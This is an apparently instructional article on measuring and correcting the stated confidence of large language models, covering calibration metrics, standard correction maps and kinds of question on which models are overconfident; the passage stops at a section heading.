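# Correcting a language model's stated confidence for known kinds of error, using small calibration sets

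## Stated confidence and how its calibration is measured

When a user asks a large language model how sure it is of an answer, it returns a figure such as 90%. This figure is the model's *stated confidence*, the probability it gives that its answer is correct. Research papers mostly call it verbalized confidence. People and software use it to decide which answers to accept and which to check, so it has to match how often the model is correct. Statisticians call this match *calibration*. For example, if a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

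Most models miss this standard, usually by stating too much confidence. Few users can retrain a commercial model, but anyone can correct its stated confidence afterwards. The user collects questions with known answers, compares the model's stated confidence with its results, and fits a rule that turns the stated figure into a more accurate one. These questions form the *calibration set*, which must be separate from the questions used to test the rule.

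### Asking for a confidence

The simplest method is to request the answer and the confidence together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked models for their best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that it was right. Another method uses two requests. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of quick uncertainty estimates, the second request repeats the question and the model's answer and asks only for the confidence. Models can also state their confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

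Some replies contain no usable number. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small open models for an answer letter and a confidence, given as a whole number up to 100. Ten followed the format in more than 96% of replies. The eleventh, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, did so in only 27.7%, although a more lenient reading recovered a confidence from 71.6%.

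A model also computes a probability for each token (word fragment) it writes, and these probabilities could serve as its confidence instead. Providers often withhold them. Anthropic's Chinese-language documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the field for token probabilities as always empty in one of the interfaces to its Claude models. Microsoft lists the same field as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to that effect for the GPT-5 series. Even where token probabilities are available, they can depend heavily on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them, the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

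A user with only a text interface can still ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This takes extra calls, and a model often repeats its mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three more answers from each of two models for each of 99 trivia questions. One model had originally answered nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three repeats gave the same wrong answer. In both models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did.

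### Ten answers, four measures

Suppose that a model answers ten questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

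ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Most studies use ten bins of equal width. In the example each confidence level falls in a bin of its own, and ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20. It equals the overconfidence here only because all three gaps point the same way. If the model had been underconfident at 60%, that gap would have offset the others in the average but not in ECE. (On a sample as small as this one ECE is itself unreliable.)

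The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A correct answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.72, for a Brier score of 0.272. Lower is better, but the score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it helps to compare it with that of a forecaster who always states the average accuracy. Stating 60% every time gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. The *Brier skill score* is the fraction by which the model improves on this, which here is 1 − 0.272/0.240 = −0.13. A negative score means that the model's stated confidence was less accurate than stating 60% for every answer.

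*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence figures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so AUROC is (11 + 8/2)/24 = 0.625. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering, with every correct answer above every wrong one, gives 1.

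A user needs at least one measure of each kind, because a calibrated score can still be useless for identifying which answers are wrong. The forecaster who always writes 60% has an ECE of zero on the ten questions and an AUROC of 0.5. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated the same case with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, where half of the answers were correct on average. A constant score of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Real models come close to this. In Shen's tests, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly. After correction, its confidence was about right on average (ECE 0.051) but almost useless for finding the errors (AUROC 0.509).

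Stated confidence can also be poorly calibrated but still help rank problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose and attempt open geometry conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its stated confidence averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, which gives a skill score of about −2.8. Its AUROC was 0.714, however, so the ranking was of some use for choosing which conjectures to work on.

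### The three standard correction maps

A *correction map* is the fitted function that turns stated confidence c into corrected confidence ĉ. The two simplest maps work on log-odds. The odds of a 90% confidence are 9 to 1, and its log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2. In general

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one fitted number T:

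ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

A T above 1 pulls every figure towards 50%. To fit T, one tries different values on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest error. Shen searched between 0.1 and 100 for the T with the lowest ECE. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, instead minimised the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the score gave a low probability to what happened.

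*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a fitted slope a and adds a fitted constant b:

ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the log-odds of the stated confidence as input and correctness as outcome. Fitting it means finding the a and b that make the right and wrong answers in the calibration set most probable. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so one has to cap it first, for example at 99%. The regression in *Pinocchio* takes the confidence itself as input, which avoids the problem.

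*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula for the curve. It fits the best non-decreasing step function:

ĉ = g(c), where g never falls as c rises and makes Σ (g(c_i) − y_i)² as small as possible

One sorts the calibration answers by stated confidence and computes the accuracy at each level. If a level has lower accuracy than the one below it, one merges the two and uses their combined accuracy. *Pinocchio* also limits the output to between 1% and 99%, so that a short run of correct answers does not produce a confidence of 100%.

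The next table shows the results of applying the maps to the ten answers. The temperature and Platt values are chosen for easy arithmetic, but the isotonic column shows the actual fit.

| Stated | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 1, b = −ln 3 | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 33% | 50% |

The isotonic map reduces ECE on these ten answers to zero and the Brier score to 0.225. This is weak evidence that the map works, because its outputs are the accuracies measured on these same answers. Separate test questions are needed for this reason.

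Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, because it only divides by T. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which is how it turns 60% into 33% in the table. Shen proves that if every stated confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, no temperature can calibrate the model. The smallest Gemma 3 answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. With a calibration set of 200 questions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.262 and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

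Recalibration does little to improve the ordering of answers by confidence. A strictly increasing map changes the confidence values but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is too whenever its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and task. Isotonic regression loses some of the order because it merges confidence values. In the same tests, it reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3.

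*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling, with 1,000 labelled examples for each of nine datasets, often cut a variant of ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but also squeezed the scores into a narrow band around the average accuracy. The paper favours temperature scaling for that reason. The objection is weaker than it looks, since a Platt map with a positive slope preserves the order of the scores as well as temperature scaling does. And if a model's scores carry little information about which answers are right, well-calibrated scores should fall in a narrow band.

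### How far stated confidence is from accuracy

The broadest recent measurement is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on six sets of questions and preregistered its analysis. It kept only the questions that every model had answered in usable form. Five models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. On multiple-choice questions, each model had to give a probability for every option, and its confidence was the probability of the option it favoured.

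Across all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The results varied widely around these averages, as the figures for two OpenAI models show.

| Question set | GPT-4o (chat): stated / correct | o3 (reasoning): stated / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 86% / 36% | 82% / 97% |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 76% / 52% | 54% / 52% |
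| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 93% / 85% | 83% / 86% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92% / 97% | 83% / 98% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 79% / 93% | 76% / 98% |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 60% / 55% | 54% / 54% |

On the easy sets, both models understate their accuracy. On the same logic puzzles, GPT-4o is overconfident by 50 points and o3 is underconfident by 15, so a question can be hard for one model and easy for another. Part of the underconfidence may come from the format, since a model that must spread its probability over four options tends to leave a little on each. In addition, a model with 98% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 2 points.

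Question sets differ in much besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only difficulty varies. *LifeEval* gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, asks for the age at death, and asks how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess k, a radius r, a starting age a and a sex s it is

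p = Σ S_i(a, s) · q_i(s), summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance that someone of age a lives to age i and q_i is the chance of dying at that age. With a radius of one year the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this *hard-easy effect* in people. Its simplest explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does.

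The team measured the slope at which overconfidence grows as the best achievable probability falls. A slope near 1 means that confidence barely changed as the questions got harder. The chat models averaged 0.73, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996, and the reasoning models averaged 0.17. Memory may explain some of this difference, because the life tables are public and many replies from three of the five reasoning models appeared to draw on their exact values. But the two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no sign of this, and their slopes of 0.18 and 0.33 were still far below the chat average.

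The same explanation fits Shen's small models. Their median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and task, and it hardly changed with model size. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence.

A single correction fitted to a mixture of easy and hard questions will lower the confidence of some answers when it should have been raised, and will lower the rest by too little. Avoiding this starts with finding the model's failure regimes, the recognisable kinds of question on which its accuracy is well below its stated confidence.

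### Fixing the wording and the scale first

A correction map takes the model's stated confidence as its input, and that number depends on how one asks for it. Models tend to state round numbers; in Michael and colleagues' data, 91.4% of the chat models' figures were multiples of five. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three question sets and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. The models used 15 to 28 different values out of a possible 101 whole numbers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. If a model states 100 on 68 of 100 calibration questions, the set gives a fairly good estimate of its accuracy when it states 100 but very little information about its accuracy when it states 70.

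Changing the scale changes the confidence a model states. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the usual 0 to 100 in every model they compared. When they offered a scale from 60 to 100, the models' replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. So a correction fitted to replies on one scale cannot be reused on another just by converting the numbers.

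A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded, even when the meaning stays the same. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Their test was small, but Xia and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. A model's confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.087 when they reworded the request for the confidence, including changes of scale, compared with 0.014 when they reworded the request for an answer.

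*Look It Up* (2025), a study of models with web search, compared two phrasings of the confidence request on 100 queries. The scores from the two phrasings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The correlation would be just as high if one phrasing added ten points to every score, but that shift would make a map fitted to the other phrasing inaccurate.

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the request presents the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a candidate answer, placed either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. On average, the models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. Spelling also has an effect. Kim and Kang found that models gave 0.114 more confidence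 to the standard form of a correct trivia answer than to another accepted form.

One should fix the prompt, the scale, the placement of the answer and the rule for reading replies before collecting any calibration data, and keep them unchanged. One should also grade the answers carefully, because a correct answer marked wrong at high confidence looks like overconfidence, and a map fitted on such labels would correct for it. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong, the measured accuracy of their two models rose from 86% to 90.9% and from 88% to 91.9%. If the prompt has to change later, the questions and reference answers can be reused, but the model must answer the questions again and the map must be refitted.

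## Finding the kinds of question on which a model is overconfident

A *failure regime* is a kind of question on which a model is clearly overconfident, and which a person or a program can recognise before knowing whether the answers are right. "Questions about local news in Marathi" can be a regime, but "questions that the model gets wrong" is not one. A regime is also specific to a model, so the logic puzzles in Michael and colleagues' study were one for GPT-4o but not for o3.

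If a model is overconfident on all questions, there is no particular kind of question to look for. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, compares a clean version of a question-answering task with one in which the evidence is buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, a large and stable gap. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. One correction for all questions may be enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Fable 5 needs a correction only when the evidence is buried.

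### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose that a model answers 50 reading questions and 50 logic puzzles, and states 80% every time.

| Kind of question | Answers | Stated | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 50 | 80% | 48 (96%) | 16 points too low |
| Logic | 50 | 80% | 32 (64%) | 16 points too high |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80 (80%) | none |

The model states 80% confidence in all 100 answers, but it is right on 96% of the reading questions and 64% of the puzzles. The overall ECE is zero because these errors in confidence cancel out. A correction map cannot help if its only input is the stated confidence, because it must return the same output for both kinds of question. A map that also took the kind of question as input could return 96% and 64%, which would lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.134. This would affect which answers fall below a *deferral threshold*, the confidence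 below which an answer goes to a human. Without the correction, a threshold of 75% lets all 100 answers through, including 20 errors, 18 of them on puzzles.

In real models too, underconfidence on one kind of question can cancel out overconfidence on another when results are averaged. GPT-4o was underconfident by 14 points on Michael and colleagues' reading questions and overconfident by 24 points when it judged supplied answers. If a test set contained 63% of the first kind and 37% of the second, GPT-4o's average confidence and accuracy would both be 78%.

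### Popular misconceptions

The natural test for misconceptions is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and Shen used it on the eleven small models. There is little evidence on larger models. The two models that Meyer and colleagues tested repeated trivia errors in every sample, including a misattributed boxer and a false account of the origin of the ambulance. But the two models made only 17 errors in total, too few to measure a gap for misconceptions alone.

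Misconceptions are also hard to tell from ignorance. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a test for this. For each question, the researchers generated ten candidate answers, asked the open model Qwen3-8B about each one separately, and added up its confidence in them, computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If the model lacks the answer and its confidence reflects that, the total should be near 0. If it holds a misconception, all its confidence should go to one false candidate, so the total should be near 1, as it is for a correct answer. If it is confident in any candidate it is shown, the total should be higher still.

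Totals tended to be higher on the questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly. This pattern fits a model that accepts several incompatible answers better than one that is confident in a single wrong answer. A user can expose the first problem by asking the model about alternative answers, but this check misses the second, because the model rejects the alternatives just as it would if its answer were right.

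### Unanswerable questions

One might expect the worst overconfidence on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. To test this and three other kinds of difficulty, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
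- High-precision mathematics, in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They mostly stated 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options, but were right more often than that. Even Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in the study, was slightly underconfident there. The multiple-choice format probably helped the models avoid overconfidence, because the prompt told them that 25 means a random guess, and a list of four colours allows an informed guess about the colour of a kiosk. The test did not cover questions without options, where a model has to produce an answer itself.

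Flash-Lite's overconfidence came mainly from spatial reasoning and word lookup. It answered 55% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and was underconfident in all four categories, so any correction that only lowers confidence would have made its calibration worse.

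Several OpenAI and Gemini models refused many of the word-lookup questions, mostly because of copyright, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A model therefore looks much better calibrated when it refuses a question it would have answered wrongly with 90% confidence.

### Obscure and invented facts

Models are often overconfident about facts that few documents mention. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models, all now old, on question sets that included TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a much harder set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o answered about 90% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07, but only 35% of the SimpleQA questions, with an ECE of 0.45. In one example, a leading model stated 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton had received a 2010 award that actually went to Michio Sugeno.

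The format of the question changes the size of this gap. When Chhikara added the correct answer and three false ones as options, GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037. GPT-4o mini's ECE also fell, from 0.75 to 0.32, but it stayed badly overconfident. A description of a regime should therefore include the format as well as the subject, because obscure facts were a regime for GPT-4o only when it had to produce the answer itself.

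Newer models show a similar weakness on local knowledge. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 201 questions that native Marathi speakers had written from regional news. The models stated their confidence after answering.

| Questions | GPT-5.4: ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6: ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA in English | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| TriviaQA translated into Marathi | 0.189 | 0.122 |
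| Local questions in Marathi | 0.287 | 0.255 |

Translation alone changed little, so "questions about local events" describes this regime better than "questions in Marathi". Kale notes that the local questions also differ from the trivia in other ways, so locality may not explain the whole increase.

Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. The models were most confident when they invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and least confident when their reasoning failed. These figures show how high confidence in a fabrication can be, but they cannot be used to estimate risk because the annotators looked only at errors. The annotators also counted a fact as invented only if the model had produced it confidently, so the high averages are partly a result of the definition.

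A sample that includes true statements gives a fairer comparison. Meyer and colleagues had a model write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia articles supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Five false claims are too few for a precise figure, but the small difference suggests why "invented facts" is not a usable regime. When the model answers, a program cannot reliably identify an invented fact from the text or the confidence, but it can often recognise that the question concerns an obscure person or a local event.

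### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Many systems measure confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree, but this misses errors that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took the answer that a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

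Agreement between samples fails here because it measures only how concentrated a model's answers are. If a model gives one particular answer to a question 95% of the time, fifteen samples will all give that answer with a probability of 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the 95% but doesn't show whether the answer is right. If a mistake in the training data made the model favour a wrong answer, it affects every sample.

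Tan and colleagues tested this with *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since a self-consistent error has no spread and a correct answer cannot have less. But asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied. This method does not use agreement between samples, so the weaker result suggests that self-consistent errors are harder for a model to recognise.

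*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of agreement between samples. It analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question in each run. The next table gives the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

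| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | Share with high agreement | Wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than the mini model's. Treating its average agreement as confidence would overestimate its accuracy by 41 points. Chance played a limited part in these errors, since on 28% of the questions every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. But some answer keys may be wrong, which would make the model look worse than it is.

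A model's repeated answers can agree partly because it favours certain option letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content across all the orders on only 35% of the questions. Shuffling the options between samples should make this bias show up as disagreement, without requiring more samples.

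Ding's main study left out reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, filled this gap with two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. The measure is the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer:

C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give the same answer and the other two differ from it and from each other, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For example, the smaller model's average C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

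A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain are more likely to recur in every sample. Reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. C might have risen because reasoning removes the easy errors and leaves different problems behind, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both settings produced at least two wrong samples. C still rose in all nine combinations that had enough of these problems.

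### Searching for regimes that nobody has named

Each of the regimes above began with someone's guess about where a model might fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that searches a large set of graded answers without such a guess. It starts from the *residual* of each answer, the outcome minus the confidence:

r_i = y_i − c_i

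A wrong answer at 90% has a residual of −0.9 and a right answer at 80% has one of +0.2. A single residual means little, because even a calibrated model is sometimes wrong at 90%. The average residual over many similar questions is informative, and its expected value at each point x in the space of questions is the *miscalibration field*:

δ(x) = E[y − c | x]

The field is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident.

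To average over similar questions, the method needs a measure of similarity. It takes the model's internal state after the model has read the prompt, and a small neural network converts that state into a list of 128 numbers, φ(x). These numbers act as coordinates. The field at a new question is then a weighted average of the residuals of training questions, with larger weights for closer ones:

δ̂(x) = Σ K_i r_i / Σ K_i, where K_i = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

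The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For example, if three neighbours have residuals of −0.9, +0.2 and −0.7 and weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the weighted sum is −1.13 and the weights add up to 2.0. The estimate is therefore −0.57, or 57 percentage points of overconfidence.

Training adjusts the coordinates to make the average of δ̂² as large as possible. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their residuals cancel and δ̂ is near zero. Moving the two kinds of answer apart increases δ̂² and reveals the hidden regimes.

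This objective also has a useless solution. The network can place every question far from all the others, so that each average contains a single residual. The squares are then large, but the field consists of noise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prevent this with a penalty on questions that have too little total weight around them:

penalty = λ · mean of max(0, 20 − m_i)², where m_i is the sum of the weights around question i

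Averaging 20 equally weighted neighbours at an accuracy of 60% gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 49 for a single residual. The final estimates can use up to 20,000 training questions, so they are usually less noisy. The researchers choose σ and λ by adding the estimated field to the confidence on separate validation questions and keeping the settings with the lowest Brier score.

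The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial examples in three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. As a whole, the data looked close to calibrated. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field, although the method was not given the cluster labels.

They then applied it to 12 models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on four benchmarks. These were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Their confidence was measured as the probability they gave to an answer letter, so stated confidence may have different regimes. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the calibration error in the worst region the method found with the error on the whole test set. In the table, a difference of at least 0.06 counts as a clear regime, and the last column gives the number of combinations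 whose 95% interval reached zero.

| Benchmark | Clear regime | Largest difference | Interval reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (which of two replies people preferred) | 7 of 12 | 0.132 | 4 of 12 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 1 of 12 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 2 of 12 | 0.110 | 8 of 12 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 3 of 12 | 0.084 | 6 of 12 |

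In the 18 combinations with a clear regime, the worst region contained 41% of the test questions on average, so most of these regimes covered more than a few unusual questions. But the largest difference on MMLU-Pro came from a region with 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions. On the medical questions, none of the Qwen or Gemma models had a hidden regime. Some other models were overconfident by a similar amount on most questions, so a single correction works well for them.

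A search like this can find patterns in noise, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reran it on six of the combinations after shuffling the training labels. The real labels gave larger differences in every case, but for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF the shuffled labels still gave an average difference of 0.063, compared with 0.135 for the real ones. A difference just above 0.06 is therefore weak evidence until someone has run the same check on it.

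The method can also correct the model's confidence, by shifting each confidence according to the field. It needs access to the model's internal state, which commercial providers do not offer, and thousands of graded answers; the smallest of the four benchmarks has about 12,000 questions. With a few hundred labelled questions, one can still use its first step. One lists the candidate kinds of question in advance, averages the residuals within each, and checks any large average on new questions, because the largest of many averages is partly due to chance.

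### Recognising a regime at answer time

To use a regime in a correction, a program has to decide whether each new question belongs to it. The simplest way is to use a rule that checks whether the question asks for exact wording, whether it offers options, or whether the user has already suggested an answer, which can lead a model into error. Rules are easy to inspect and always give the same result for the same text, but they miss any question whose wording doesn't reveal the problem.

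Topic labels apply to more questions but may not match the regions where a model is over- or underconfident. Chhikara compared four types of SimpleQA question and described those about people as the most difficult. Yet the nine models' average ECE on free answers was 0.71 for people, 0.72 for dates, 0.72 for numbers and 0.63 for places, so these labels would hardly change the correction for a typical model. They would matter more for GPT-4o, whose ECE was 0.53 for numbers and 0.35 for places. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar mismatch for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, where each region of over- or underconfidence contained a mixture of subjects.

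A trained classifier can use signals that are not visible in the wording. Tan and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict errors from a model's internal state. On errors that Qwen2.5-7B made repeatedly on science questions, a probe of the model's own state had an AUROC of 0.825. When a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, read the same answers, a probe of its state reached 0.874, and the two together reached 0.879. Since the larger model's probe did almost as well alone, a user could in principle run an open model over the answers of a closed one. The AUROC of the first probe fell to 0.749 when the researchers trained it on general trivia instead of science questions.

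One can also ask another model for its judgement. This helps only if the two models make different errors, and the evidence on that is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with 38% expected by chance. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly and used free answers, which give two models many more ways to be wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

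A model that judges answers makes mistakes even when it has a source to check against. In Meyer and colleagues' study of biographies, Claude Sonnet 5 compared each claim with the Wikipedia article and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the article contradicted only five of them.

Detector mistakes also distort the estimate of how overconfident the model is inside a regime. One can express that overconfidence as a *risk parameter*:

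ρ = 1 − accuracy / mean stated confidence

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions belong to a regime and that the model states 90% confidence on all of them. A detector flags 80% of the regime questions and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 800.

| Group | Questions | Accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the regime | 200 | 45% | 0.50 |
| Outside it | 800 | 90% | 0 |
| Flagged | 240 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Not flagged | 760 | 88% | 0.03 |

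The flagged group contains 160 regime questions and 80 others, so its risk is a mixture of the two. If the model's average confidence is the same inside and outside the regime, then

ρ_flagged = p · ρ_inside + (1 − p) · ρ_outside

where p is the share of flagged questions that really belong to the regime. Here p is two thirds. If p were one quarter, the share of correct flags in the biography study, ρ for the flagged group would be only 0.13. The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answers are right. A probe trained to predict errors breaks this assumption, because the ordinary questions that it flags are also more likely to be wrong.

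The lower figure of 0.33 is right for this detector because it reduces the stated confidence of flagged answers from 90% to their true accuracy of 60%. Measuring ρ on hand-picked regime questions would instead give 0.50 and reduce their confidence to 45%, which is 15 points too low. One should therefore estimate ρ from the calibration questions that the detector flags. That estimate holds only while the regime stays equally common. If only 50 of the next 1,000 questions belong to it, the same detector will flag 40 of them along with 95 ordinary ones. The flagged answers will then be right 77% of the time, but the correction will still reduce their confidence to 60%.

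## Lowering stated confidence by the estimated risk

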